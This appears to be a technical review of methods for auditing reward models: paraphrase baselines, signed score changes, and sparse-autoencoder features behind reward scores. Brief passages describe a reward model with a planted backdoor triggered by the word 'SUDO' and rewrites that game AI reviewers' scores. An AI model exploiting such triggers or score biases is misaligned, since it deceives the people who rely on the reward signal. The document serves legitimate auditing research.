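Two checks suggest that the method detects real effects without being oversensitive. When the researchers swapped the patient's gender and asked the 8B model "Is this patient male?", its answer changed in 87% of cases, 84 percentage points above the baseline. Making the patient a year older had no significant effect on that answer by four of the five metrics, and the fifth was borderline.

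A small effect can remain after comparison with neutral paraphrases, as it did on Bias-in-Bios. For 4,472 biographies of professors and nurses, changing the gender to female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5, which multiplies the odds by 0.6. The models were usually so confident that this change flipped their predictions less than one percentage point more often than paraphrasing did.

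Yang and colleagues used small medical datasets, and a paraphrase may alter the meaning of the text, which would enlarge the baseline and hide real effects. For example, "somewhat" and "fairly" are close, but a doctor might read them differently. The researchers therefore describe the gender edits as indistinguishable from paraphrasing, which does not prove that gender has no effect.

The Q-Pain result needs more caution than its summary suggests. The test measured GPT-2 Large's average probability of denying pain treatment. Changing the patient's demographics and paraphrasing the text both had significant effects, but one does not necessarily explain the other. GPT-5.2 wrote the paraphrases, while the demographic versions used a template filled with different names and descriptions, so any shift caused by GPT-5.2's style is absent from the demographic comparison. The paraphrase results show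 that GPT-2 Large reacts to wording in general, which weakens the case for racial bias but does not refute it.

### Why reward models need the average change

Nobody has tested how well this method transfers to reward models, so the argument from here on is an inference from the results above. The main difference is that a reward model gives a score, and an audit averages signed changes in that score. Suppose an edit to completion $i$ changes the score by

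$$\Delta_i = \tau + c + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $\tau$ is the effect of the attribute, $c$ is the average effect of the rewriter's tidying, and $\varepsilon_i$ is the reward model's erratic response to the particular wording, which averages zero. If $\varepsilon_i$ has a standard deviation of one point, its average size, ignoring sign, is about 0.8 points however many completions the auditor tests. But its signed average over 400 completions will usually be within 0.1 points of zero. The erratic responses that account for many flipped answers in a study like MedQA would therefore have little effect on the audit, but averaging would not reduce the tidying effect $c$.

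The useful baseline for a reward model is therefore the average signed change from a paraphrase by the same rewriter:

$$\hat c = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[r(x_i, y_i^{\text{para}}) - r(x_i,y_i)\big]$$

Comparing only the sizes of the changes could hide a real bias. If an edit raises every score by one point, and paraphrasing raises half the scores by one point and lowers the other half by one, the typical size is the same. But the average change is 1 for the edit and 0 for paraphrasing. DiscrimEval may contain a case like this. Changing the profile from white to Black raised the larger Llama model's log-odds of a favorable decision by 1.00 on average, enough to move a probability from 50% to 73%, yet none of the size-based tests was significant. *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* (2026), a study of AI judges of edited images, similarly notes that a change too small to stand out from a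 judge's random variation can still have a consistent direction.

The signed estimate depends on the choice of baseline. In a regression on Q-Pain, changing the patients from white to Asian lowered GPT-2 Large's log-odds of treatment by 0.087 when the baseline was an irrelevant sentence at the start of the prompt, and by 0.004 when it was a paraphrase. The demographic edit was the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the baselines.

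In Bias-in-Bios the two baselines gave similar answers, −0.49 and −0.49 for the larger model and −0.57 and −0.52 for the smaller one. A likely reason is that equal numbers of biographies went from male to female and from female to male. If $b$ is the average shift from the baseline text and $c$ the shift that any gender swap causes, the estimate is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[(\tau + c - b) - (-\tau + c - b)\big] = \tau$$

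Both $b$ and $c$ cancel. The effect of tidying cancels in the same way when an audit adds the attribute to half of a set of equally untidy completions and removes it from the other half, but not when the audit only adds attributes.

### Evidence that rewriting shifts average scores

Studies of AI reviewers, which score scientific papers, suggest that $c$ is often nonzero. *LLM-REVal* (2025) reports that the average score of a set of human-written papers rose from 5.69 to 5.94 after a language model polished 40% of the text.

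In *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) had two language models rewrite 120 papers in opposite directions, for example with more emphasis on the evidence or with less. Five AI reviewers scored every version. The last two columns are calculated from the published averages.

| What the rewriter changed | More of it | Less of it | Average of the two | Half the difference |
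|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emphasis on evidence | +0.289 | −0.303 | −0.007 | 0.296 |
| Assertive claims of novelty | +0.187 | −0.353 | −0.083 | 0.270 |
| Prominence of contributions | +0.192 | +0.049 | +0.121 | 0.072 |
| Technical register | +0.142 | +0.034 | +0.088 | 0.054 |

For the last two properties, scores rose whether the rewriter increased or decreased the property. An auditor who tested only one direction might conclude that reviewers like plainer language, or that they like more technical language. The average of the two directions is a rough estimate of the effect of rewriting itself, but it is accurate only if increasing and decreasing the property have equal and opposite effects. For example, making claims more cautious may lower scores more than making them more assertive raises them. A neutral paraphrase would measure the effect of rewriting without this assumption.

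Rewriting can also lower scores. In *Style over Substance?* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 504 original papers higher than both more confident and less confident rewrites of them. The models may penalize rewritten text or prefer a moderate level of confidence. Scoring a neutral paraphrase would help to tell which.

The size of the score change also depends on the rewriting tool. *Lost in Translation* (2026) measured how far rewording moved models' scores on a test of stereotypes. The typical gap was 0.005 when Claude reworded the items and 0.019 to 0.030 when a machine translated them into another language and back. A baseline from one tool would be wrong for edits made with another, so the auditor should use the same tool for the neutral paraphrases and the targeted edits.

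Li and colleagues also found that rewriting tended to raise the scores of papers that originally scored low and lower the scores of those that scored high. This could affect He and colleagues' two-way test. The lower-scoring completion, to which the rewriter adds the behavior, is more likely to contain wording that happens to reduce its score, so almost any rewording might raise it. The reverse applies to the higher-scoring completion. An explanation could then pass both halves of the test even if the behavior it names has no effect on the score. Neutral paraphrases of the same two completions would show how often this happens.

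### Paraphrases in research on reward models

No published audit of a reward model appears to have used paraphrased completions as the baseline for a targeted edit, though several studies use paraphrases for other purposes.

*Judging in Latent Space* (2026) comes closest to this comparison. It studies a model that compares two responses using a written list of criteria. For each of 398 pairs, the researchers either reversed one criterion or reworded it without changing its meaning. One criterion was that the response be concise. The paraphrased version was that it be brief, and the reversed version was that it give thorough and enriching details. The researchers measured signed shifts in preference under both versions, because a shift under the paraphrase would mean that the criterion's meaning was not the only cause of the change in preference. The paraphrases work like a baseline, but the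 researchers edited the judging instructions and left the completions unchanged.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, reworded the user's prompt in three ways and scored the same responses again with seven reward models. The rewording accounted for 1% to 5% of the total variance in scores, so these models seem fairly stable when the prompt is reworded. The result doesn't show how rewording the responses would affect their scores. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also distinguish the average size of the score shift from its average signed value.

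Other researchers treat sensitivity to paraphrases as the fault to find or repair. *reWordBench* (2025) adds a training penalty that grows with the square of the difference between the scores of a completion and its paraphrase. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) counts how often reward models for robots rate the same attempt as a success under one wording of the goal and a failure under another. According to *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026), researchers who study LLM judges conventionally call any significant average change under a meaning-preserving edit a bias. On that view, $\hat c$ is a result in its own right. If a reward model gives every paraphrase by GPT-4o an extra 0.3 points, it favors GPT-4o's wording, and the developer should know that. The auditor still has to subtract those points before reporting a preference for anything else.

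### An audit with four arms

Combining a paraphrase with double rewriting takes one more rewrite per completion. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a reward model favors answers that end with a summary, and starts with 400 answers that have none. The scores in this example are invented.

| Arm | What the rewriter does | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Nothing | 2.00 |
| Paraphrase | Rewords the answer without adding a summary | 2.30 |
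| Target edit | Adds a summary | 2.90 |
| Target edit reversed | Removes the summary from the edited answer | 2.45 |

An ordinary audit would report the 0.90-point difference between the target edit and the original. The paraphrase gained 0.30 points without adding a summary, so a third of the 0.90 probably comes from rewriting. The target edit scored 0.60 points higher than the paraphrase. If the individual differences between the two have a standard deviation of 1.2 points, the 95% confidence interval for the mean difference is about 0.48 to 0.72.

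The double-rewrite estimate, which compares the target edit with its reversal, is 0.45. This is lower than the paraphrase estimate of 0.60 because the reversed answers score 0.15 more than the paraphrases, although neither group should contain a summary. The auditor should read some of the reversed answers to find out why. The rewriter may have added a clearer introduction along with the summary and kept it when removing the summary, in which case 0.45 is the better estimate. If the reversed answers still contain part of the summary, 0.60 is better. The second pass might also have tidied the text further, which the auditor could check by paraphrasing the paraphrases.

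If the reversed answers instead scored below the paraphrases, removing the summary may also have deleted useful content, which would make the double-rewrite estimate too high. With only the original and two rewrites to compare, this loss could go unnoticed because tidying the text might raise scores enough to offset it.

The paraphrase must change the rest of the answer as much as the target edit does. If the target edit only appends a sentence, it tidies nothing else, so subtracting the score gain from a full paraphrase would make the attribute's effect look too small. If tidying raises the score by $c_T$ points in the target edit and $c_P$ points in the paraphrase, the error in the estimated effect is $c_T - c_P$. The auditor can use a program to compare the texts and count the changes outside the added passage.

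The paraphrase must also leave the audited attribute unchanged. Making an answer slightly more formal would distort an audit of formality, though it is harmless in an audit of summaries. Some answers have no neutral paraphrase. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) used GPT-4.1 to paraphrase completions, and a manual check found 39 of 40 valid. The invalid one was for a question whose answer has only one correct wording, such as the name of a country.

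An LLM judge can help check that a paraphrase is neutral, preferably with a checklist. In *Same Change, Different Meaning*, a checklist cut four judges' rates of wrongly approving broadly rewritten passages by 24 to 76 percentage points.

### What a paraphrase leaves in place

A paraphrase baseline removes the effect of changes that the rewriter makes in every edit, but not of changes that appear only with the target attribute. In the example, suppose that tidying adds 0.30 points, the clearer introduction 0.15, the extra length of the summary 0.35 and the summary itself 0.10, for the total of 0.90 in the ordinary audit. The four averages would be the same if the length added 0.45 and the summary itself nothing, because no arm has the extra length without the summary.

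The refusal to discuss chemtrails is a harder case. A neutral paraphrase of "I can't help with that" might be "I'm unable to assist with this", which is about as short and curt. Subtracting its score would probably leave most of the rise of about three points, and the remainder would still combine the effect of the referral with the effects of the changes that came with it. The auditor also could not match the amount of text changed. Adding 13 words to a five-word refusal changes about 260% of its length, and a paraphrase on that scale would need padding. Yang and colleagues met the same difficulty with their largest edits. Padding would itself affect the reward model's score.

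Sometimes the auditor can reverse the intended change while leaving an unwanted one in place. Bharadwaj and colleagues asked GPT-4o to turn vague answers back into specific ones of roughly the same length. If GPT-4o complied, the two versions differed in vagueness but not in length, so comparing their scores excluded any bonus for length. Similarly, the auditor could ask the rewriter to replace the summary with an equally long passage that summarizes nothing. The score difference would then depend on what the replacement says, so the auditor would need to try several replacements.

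## What internal features show about a reward model's preferences

Adding a summary to an answer also makes it longer, and an auditor who sees only the scores can't tell which change affected them. The audits described so far use only the text that goes into a reward model and the score that comes out. When the model is open, researchers can also read the numbers it computes in between. If some of those numbers tracked length and others tracked summaries, an auditor could check which ones affected the score.

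Researchers look inside the reward model for features, which are quantities that each respond to a particular kind of text. A feature can be active in a text and correlate with the score without affecting it. Suppose a feature is active in apologies, and apologies mostly occur in polite refusals of harmful requests, which score well. The feature will then correlate with high scores even if it has no effect on them. To show that a feature affects the score, researchers have to change its activity while keeping the text the same, then recompute the score.

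### How a sparse autoencoder works

A language model represents each token as a list of numbers called its activation, which each layer updates. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama models behind many reward models, the list has 4,096 entries. A single entry rarely has a clear meaning. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, neural networks often represent more features than they have dimensions, so several features have to share entries. Researchers call this superposition.

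A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to undo the sharing. It has a dictionary of features, usually several times larger than the activation, and describes each activation as a mixture of a few of them. An encoder first calculates how active each feature is. For an activation $h$, a common form is

$$a = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(h - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big)$$

The entry $a_i$ is the activity of feature $i$. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so a feature is either off or positive. A decoder then tries to rebuild the activation:

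$$\hat h = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i a_i d_i$$

Here $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, a list of numbers as long as $h$. The autoencoder learns the directions, the matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ and the constants $b_{\text{enc}}$ and $b_{\text{dec}}$ from a large collection of activations. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a training loss with two parts, one for accurate reconstruction and one for sparsity. A standard version is

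$$\|h-\hat h\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i a_i$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second penalizes the total activity. Some autoencoders drop this penalty and keep only the $K$ most active features.

The penalty on total activity favors sparser descriptions of an activation. Suppose activations have two entries and the dictionary has three directions, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The activation (1.2, 1.6) can be rebuilt exactly from 1.2 units of the first direction plus 1.6 of the second, or from 2 units of the third alone. The total activity is 2.8 for the pair and 2.0 for the single feature, so the penalty selects the single feature. This description may or may not match how the reward model uses the activation.

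Features are numbered but unlabeled after training. To label a feature, researchers collect passages in which it is active and ask a person or a language model what they have in common. The label summarizes those passages and can be imprecise. In a reward model described below, GPT-4o gave one feature a label about communication, privacy and ethics. The passages printed for that feature include advice about sensitive information, but also a stock closing line that invites further questions.

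### From features to a score

A reward model's last step multiplies the final activation by a fixed list of weights $w$ and adds a constant $b_r$. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, a software library for studying reward models, uses this to split the score among features. With the reconstruction error included, the formula is

$$r = b_r + w^\top b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i a_i\,(w^\top d_i) + w^\top(h - \hat h)$$

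If a feature has an activity of 2 and $w^\top d_i$ is 0.3, it contributes 0.6 points. The last term is the part of the score that no feature in the dictionary accounts for, and it may not be small. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *SteerRM* that replacing activations with their reconstructions shifted scores by 0.65 to 1.14 points in the first ten layers, although the autoencoders came from the original language model, not the reward models.

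The formula is exact only at the last layer. At an earlier layer, the rest of the network still processes the features and can combine them in ways a sum can't capture.

A large direct contribution to the score also doesn't guarantee a large effect on it. Nadaf divided two reward models into 64 components each, two per layer, and calculated each one's direct contribution to the score. Nadaf then replaced each component's output for the better answer with its output for the worse one and recomputed the score. The ranking of components by contribution hardly agreed with the ranking by change in score. Over three pairs of answers, the average rank correlation was −0.256 for a Skywork reward model and −0.027 for ArmoRM.

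On one pair of answers about helpfulness, a component in the Skywork model's last layer made the largest direct contribution to the score, 5.60 points, but replacing it had almost no effect. Replacing a component in the first layer moved the score by 30.31 points. Nadaf attributes this to redundancy, since other parts of the network can compensate for a late change, while every later layer depends on the first. The test covered only one pair for each of three qualities in each model, and it examined whole components rather than features. Nadaf proposed checking whether a few features account for most of the variation in scores, but had not run that experiment.

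### Switching features off

In 2024, two researchers trained sparse autoencoders, each with about 32,000 features, on six layers of a reward model with about 7 billion parameters. They took the 2,000 pairs of answers with the largest score gaps, used a quick approximation to pick 300 promising features, and then switched these off one at a time. One feature was active on the words "I don't know". Switching it off raised one answer's score from 4.79 to 6.02, which is direct evidence that the feature lowered the score.

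The researchers also wrote new texts to check their interpretations of the features. Answers that told the user "you're right" and "I stand corrected" scored much higher, even in conversations where the original answer was correct. Switching off three features related to those phrases removed only part of the gain. The preference model scored web addresses very low, and switching off the five strongest related features removed only part of that penalty. The rest of each effect could have come from other features, from the reconstruction error, or from something else that differed between the texts.

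This preference model was weak even by the standards of its time, so such crude behavior may be rarer in later models. Before settling on a search that uses only text and scores, Wang and colleagues also tried to find undesirable features that raise the score. They report that these initial experiments were "not as fruitful", but they think the approach deserves more study.

### Features that differ between chosen and rejected answers

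A cheaper approach is to look for features that are more active in the answers that people preferred. Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, did this for safety. They trained two small Llama reward models on about 102,000 pairs of answers and an autoencoder with 16,384 features on each model's activations. For every feature, they added up its activity over the chosen answers, $A_i^+$, and over the rejected ones, $A_i^-$, and calculated

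$$s_i = \frac{A_i^+ - A_i^-}{A_i^+ + A_i^- + C}$$

The constant $C$ is the average of $A^+ + A^-$ over all features, and it keeps rarely active features from getting extreme values. GPT-4o then rated the features with the largest positive or negative values for relevance to safety, and the researchers kept 32 with the top rating.

The value $s_i$ measures an association between a feature and the choices in the dataset, so it has the weaknesses of any comparison of averages. It uses total activity, so if the chosen answers were longer, a feature that is active at the end of every sentence would get a positive value. Filtering by GPT-4o's rating should remove features that are clearly unrelated to safety, but not a feature that tracks both safety and length. *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (2026) has a similar problem when it compares features in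 1,000 high-reward and 1,000 low-reward pieces of reasoning, because the high-reward ones are also longer.

Shi and colleagues also had people rate 500 randomly chosen features. These ratings matched GPT-4o's exactly for more than 80% of the features and never differed by more than two points on the five-point scale. Because the raters saw the same passages as GPT-4o, the agreement confirms only that GPT-4o read the passages much as people did, not that the reward model uses a feature in the way its label suggests.

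GPT-4o described the top-ranked feature as content that engages in or promotes harmful, explicit or discriminatory material. Yet the feature's $s_i$ is +0.59, so it was at least 3.9 times as active in the chosen answers as in the rejected ones. Taken literally, the description would imply that the chosen answers, which are the safer ones, promote more harm. More likely, the feature responds to harmful topics, and a good refusal names the harm it is refusing to assist. An auditor who relied on the description alone could wrongly conclude that the reward model favors harmful answers.

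To test the 32 features, Shi and colleagues used them to pick training data. They reversed the labels of the 5% of pairs in which the chosen answer looked safest by these features, then trained a new reward model. In the smaller model, accuracy on safety questions fell from 92.3% to 71.8%, while accuracy on ordinary chat rose from 89.4% to 91.3%. Reversing a random 5% left safety accuracy at 92.8%. Removing the 4% of pairs that looked worst raised safety accuracy to 94.2%.

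The features worked well for finding training pairs that teach safety. These results do not show that the features influence the score, because the researchers changed only the data. A language model asked to pick out the pairs about safety might have found many of the same examples.

### A reward model whose score is a sum of features

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, built the features into the reward model itself. Their design, SARM, cuts a language model off at its middle layer and attaches the encoder of a sparse autoencoder there. The encoder reads the activation of the last token, and the score is a weighted sum of the results:

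$$r(x,y) = \sum_i w_i a_i$$

In the version based on an 8-billion-parameter model, the dictionary has 65,536 features, and at most 192 can be active at once. With no decoder, there is no reconstruction error, so anyone can trace a score exactly to 192 or fewer numbers. The reward model did not perform worse as a result. It scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, compared with 71.8 for an established Skywork model and 68.4 for the same design with a random encoder in place of the trained one.

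The weights look sensible, with a negative weight for a feature labelled as harmful actions and advice and a positive one for a feature labelled as calculations and programming. Zhang and colleagues then chose the feature most associated with safe answers, multiplied its weight by a constant and rescored the answers in RewardBench 2. Scores rose for the preferred answers to safety questions and hardly changed for the rest.

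In this design, however, changing a weight must change the score. If the researchers multiply $w_i$ by $c$, the score moves by

$$\Delta r = (c-1)\,w_i a_i$$

for every text in which the feature is active. What the experiment tests is where the feature is active, and it does seem to be active mainly in good answers to safety questions. Even this is somewhat uncertain, because the comparison group combined bad answers to safety questions with all the answers on other subjects. A shift among the bad answers could disappear in such a large group.

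SARM shows which features produced a score, but an auditor usually wants to know which property of the text produced it. Adding a source to an answer may change many of the 192 active features, and some of them may respond to the extra length or a more formal tone. The score is an exact sum of the features' contributions, but this doesn't show how each property of the text affects the features. Training also adjusts the layers below the encoder while the encoder stays fixed, so a feature may respond to slightly different text than it did in the original language model. Zhang and colleagues partly address this by labelling the features after training.

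### Features behind unstable preferences

Small changes to a pair of answers can reverse a reward model's choice between them. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) looks for the features responsible in four reward models, including the Skywork-V2-8B model that Wang and colleagues audited. The test used only pairs that the model originally ranked correctly, and the researchers changed them in three ways until the ranking flipped. They had GPT-4o reword the tokens the score was most sensitive to, or they added a warning to the better answer and a reassuring remark to the worse one. For a reward model with a planted flaw, they inserted the trigger word "SUDO" in the prompt.

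The researchers first trained a small classifier to tell changed pairs from the originals. For Skywork-V2-8B on a set of questions about harmful behavior, it recognized paraphrased pairs with 94.6% accuracy using the autoencoder's features, but only 50.9% using the raw activations. The features come from those activations, so the information must be present in both. The gap may be partly because the researchers averaged over all the tokens in an answer, which can blur a few strong signals more in the raw activations than in the features.

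The classifier's high accuracy shows that different features are active in the changed text, but not that those features caused the ranking to reverse. GPT-4o wrote all the paraphrases, so a feature that responds to GPT-4o's style could identify them. A better comparison would add neutral GPT-4o paraphrases that did not reverse the ranking and test whether the classifier can distinguish them from the ones that did.

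The next experiment does test for an effect. While the reward model scored the answers, the researchers suppressed the features whose activity had risen most after the changes. The table gives results for the questions about harmful behavior.

| Reward model | Change to the pair | Flipped pairs corrected | Unchanged pairs still ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2-8B | Paraphrase | 29.5% | 85.8% |
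| Skywork-V2-8B | Added remarks | 25.2% | 83.9% |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen3-4B | Paraphrase | 44.0% | 76.8% |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen3-4B | Added remarks | 60.5% | 74.8% |
| Model with planted flaw | Trigger word | 95.1% | 95.6% |

The evidence is strong for the trigger word, where suppressing the features undid nearly all the flips and did little other damage. Most paraphrase flips remained, so the suppressed features can't fully explain them. The procedure also disturbed between 14% and 23% of the unchanged pairs in the paraphrase test for the two Skywork models. Some of that damage, and perhaps some of the corrections, could come from replacing the activations with imperfect reconstructions. Scoring the reconstructions without suppressing anything would separate the effect of reconstruction from that of suppression.

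A second method worked better in most cases. It leaves the reward model as it is and adds a correction to the score. It learns to calculate this correction from the features by training on examples of flipped pairs. For Skywork-V2-8B, this corrected 81.3% of the flips caused by added remarks and kept 96.1% of the unchanged pairs correct. The correction is useful, but it can work even if the features only predict which answers need correcting, so its success is weak evidence about what caused the flips.

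The edits may also change something that matters. In one printed example, a user describes feeling better when drunk. The preferred answer begins by saying that the user may drink to calm down when stressed. GPT-4o's paraphrase starts with "Wow" and calls alcohol the user's "go-to". A reward model that scored the paraphrase lower might be responding to its flippant tone, and people might score it lower for the same reason.

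### When the labels overlap

Features with different labels may not measure separate quantities. This is comparatively easy to test in ArmoRM, which combines 19 scores into one, because its developers named the scores themselves and nobody has to guess the names from example texts. The names include helpfulness, correctness and safety. Across 1,600 answers from a public preference dataset, the helpfulness and correctness scores correlate at 0.943, and safety and honesty at 0.863. Of the 171 possible pairs of scores, 25 have a correlation above 0.7.

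A high correlation could simply mean that helpful answers tend to be correct. To check, an independent researcher collected about 200 pairs of answers that human raters had judged clearly different in helpfulness but similar in correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The helpfulness score picked the more helpful answer in 67% of the pairs. The scores for safety, harmlessness and instruction-following did so in 71%, and the engagement score in 72%. With so few pairs, differences of a few points could be chance, but the helpfulness score was not visibly better than the others at picking the more helpful answer. The verbosity score did better at its own task, picking the wordier answer in 95% of pairs chosen to differ in verbosity.

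The overlap does not come mainly from the weights. ArmoRM calculates each score by multiplying the same activation $h$ by a different list of weights, and these lists point in almost unrelated directions. But for two lists $w_j$ and $w_k$, the covariance of the scores is

$$\mathrm{Cov}(w_j^\top h,\; w_k^\top h) = w_j^\top \Sigma\, w_k$$

where $\Sigma$ describes how the entries of the activation vary together. Even if $w_j$ and $w_k$ are at right angles, the scores will be correlated when the activations they read tend to change together. Features with distinct directions can overlap in practice for the same reason.

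Nadaf used contrasting pairs of texts to calculate internal directions for six qualities, then added each direction to the Skywork model's activations. Adding one unit of "confidence" raised the score by 0.77 points. Adding one unit of "hedging", which should be close to its opposite, also raised it, by 0.71. Adding "verbosity" raised the score by 0.91, although the longer text tended to score lower in the three pairs of texts Nadaf used to test for length bias.

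These interventions add little to what the directions already show. For all six qualities, the effect is between 2.8 and 3 times the direction's alignment with the reward model's final weights, as one would expect if the final layer multiplied the added direction by those weights. Puzzlingly, confidence and hedging both align with a higher score. The pairs of texts used to calculate each direction may also have differed in something else, such as general quality, which the direction would then include. A direction named "hedging" may therefore represent more than hedging, just as an edit meant to change only hedging may change other qualities.

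## Whether tracking features can catch unintended changes

Features could help an auditor check whether an edit changed more than intended. When a rewriter adds a source to an answer, the auditor could list every feature that became more or less active and see whether anything besides the source changed. If a feature for numbered lists became more active, for example, the rewriter probably also reformatted the answer.

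No published study appears to have used feature tracking to look for unintended changes in the edited pairs from a reward model audit. Researchers have tested parts of the idea, and the closest experiment was on detectors of AI-written text. The results suggest that feature tracking could find many unintended changes but could not prove that an edit has none.

### From an edited pair to a list of changes

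Let $a_i$ be the average activity of feature $i$ over the tokens of the original completion, and $a_i'$ its average over the edited one. The gradient $g_i$ is the rate at which the score rises when the feature becomes slightly more active on every token. The change in score is then

$$\Delta r = \sum_i g_i\,(a_i' - a_i) + e$$

where $e$ is whatever the features and the approximation miss. An audit could use this equation as follows.

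1. The auditor runs both completions through the reward model, encodes the activations at one layer with a sparse autoencoder, and averages each feature over the tokens.
2. The auditor multiplies each feature's change by its gradient to estimate its contribution to the score change.
3. The auditor sorts the features into those that belong to the target attribute and the rest.
4. To confirm the largest contributions, the auditor switches those features off in both completions and scores them again.
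5. The auditor repeats this for many pairs and averages the contributions.

Suppose adding a source to an answer raises its score by 1.20 points. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| Feature | Change in activity | Points per unit | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names a study or publication | +0.8 | +0.5 | +0.40 |
| Numbered lists | +0.6 | +0.6 | +0.36 |
| Expressions of doubt | −0.3 | −0.8 | +0.24 |
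| British spelling | +0.9 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| Total | | | +1.00 |

The feature for sources accounts for only a third of the 1.20 points. The new list and the missing doubts account for half, and the remaining 0.20 points are unexplained. British spelling changed the most but had no effect on the score, so ranking the features by how much they changed would have put it first.

The auditor then switches off the list feature in both texts, and the score gap falls from 1.20 to 0.90, a drop of 0.30 that is close to the predicted 0.36. Switching off the doubt feature lowers the gap by only 0.05, far less than the predicted 0.24. The gradient may have been wrong, or other features may carry the same information. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) warns that finding no effect in such a test does not prove that a feature is irrelevant. The auditor could settle whether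 the missing doubts affect the score by putting them back into the edited text and scoring it again.

Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, give an example of why the gradient matters. The language model Gemma-2-9B assigns a probability of 0.349 to "Turkish" as the continuation of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". A statistical method that used only observed activity ranked one feature first for such prompts, but switching that feature off barely changed the probability. Switching off the feature ranked 23rd raised the probability to 0.403, although this altered the activations only a quarter as much as switching off the first.

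The researchers picked that example afterwards as an illustration, but their overall results agree with it. Across four language models, when switching off a feature had an effect, the gradient correctly predicted its direction in 91% to 97% of cases. A regression on the feature's activity at the final token was right in only 17% to 35%, partly because many features were active only on earlier tokens, so the regression predicted no change.

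The gradient describes small changes. Guo and colleagues found that it remained a good guide when they raised a feature by up to its highest observed activity, but for most features it failed at five times that amount. A text edit should usually keep each feature within the range where the gradient is reliable. However, Guo and colleagues changed one feature at a time, and a rewrite may change hundreds together. The effects can then interact, as the source and the tidy formatting did in the earlier example, so the auditor should calculate the gradient for both the original and the edited text.

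### The nearest experiment

In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026) measured how much a rewriter changes besides the feature it is asked to remove. They built detectors that add up the contributions of labelled features to judge whether a language model wrote a text. They took 1,000 documents from each of two collections, one of peer reviews and one of general text. For each document, they gave Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite the description of one active feature at a time and asked it to paraphrase the document to remove only that feature.

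Every change is expressed as a multiple of the feature's typical activity, so 1.0 means a shift as large as that activity. The last column gives the rank correlation between the effect of switching a feature off inside the detector and the effect of rewriting the text to remove it. The table covers only features with reliable descriptions.

| Texts | Features from | Change in target feature | Average change in each other active feature | Agreement |
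|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer reviews | The detector | 0.74 | 0.14 | 0.80 |
| Peer reviews | The original language model | 0.63 | 0.07 | 0.81 |
| General text | The detector | 0.63 | 0.27 | 0.62 |
| General text | The original language model | 0.38 | 0.12 | 0.41 |

In every case, the rewriter changed the target feature more than it changed the other features on average. But a peer review had about 50 active features in the detector's own set. If each of the others shifted by 0.14, their shifts added up to nearly seven units, about nine times the shift in the target. The rewrites were therefore far from minimal, although many of these shifts would have had little effect on the verdict and some would have canceled out.

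Tracking individual features could separate clean edits from messy ones. One feature responded to the word "paper" in peer reviews. Switching it off changed the detector's log-odds by 0.22 on average, and rewriting the text without the word changed them by 0.23. The other features hardly moved (0.04). Another feature responded to capitalized words at the start of sentences in general text. Switching it off changed the log-odds by 0.23, but rewriting the text changed them by 1.60 and shifted the other features by 0.36 on average. Most of that rewrite's effect therefore probably came from something other than the capitals.

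An auditor of a reward model could make the same comparison. If editing an attribute out of the text has a much larger effect than switching off its features, and many other features change too, the edit probably changed something else that matters. The reverse pattern is harder to interpret, because one feature may represent only part of the attribute.

The experiment supports the procedure only indirectly. Dugan and colleagues ran it to check their feature descriptions and did not use the other features' changes to correct an estimate. Those changes are also easier to account for in their detectors than in an ordinary reward model, because the final classifier adds up the features.

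### Finding format features from pairs

The best evidence that paired texts can reveal the features behind a reward model's score comes from SteerRM, a method Sun and colleagues developed to reduce format bias. They had GPT-4.1 mini write answers with Markdown, the symbols that produce headings, lists and bold text, and then remove only those symbols. For 500 such pairs, they averaged each feature's activity over the tokens and picked the ten features whose activity rose most strongly and consistently with the formatting. They then set these features to zero while the reward model scored new answers.

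The researchers tested six reward models on RM-Bench. Accuracy rose by 7.3 percentage points on average where the correct answer was plainer than the wrong one. It fell by 5.1 points where the correct answer had the better formatting, and by about one point where the two matched. A method that had only damaged the reward models would probably have lowered accuracy in all three cases. The researchers also tried subtracting the average difference in activations without an autoencoder, which reduced overall accuracy to between 48% and 60%, where chance is 50%.

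Part of the effect may come from the autoencoder itself, because SteerRM replaces the original activations with reconstructions. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* describes how to avoid this by adding the reconstruction error back, so that an edit that changes no features returns exactly the original activation.

Markdown is an unusually favorable case because the formatted and plain versions should contain the same words. Even so, in the printed sample pair, an answer about a birthday party, the plain version unintentionally omits the words of the heading "Planning Tips" along with the symbols. SteerRM treats every consistent difference within its pairs as formatting, so if GPT-4.1 mini often dropped headings, some of the selected features could respond to the words in headings.

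The features selected also depend on the number of pairs. With 50 pairs, only three of the ten selected features matched those from the full 500, and with 100 pairs, six did. A list of changed features from a few dozen edits will therefore probably include a good deal of noise.

### Features that inherit a bundle of differences

When two sets of texts differ in several ways, the features that separate them may track any of those differences. *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* shows how this can mislead. The researchers trained an autoencoder on activations from high-reward and low-reward reasoning. A few of its features separated the two groups cleanly, which could suggest that those features measured reasoning quality.

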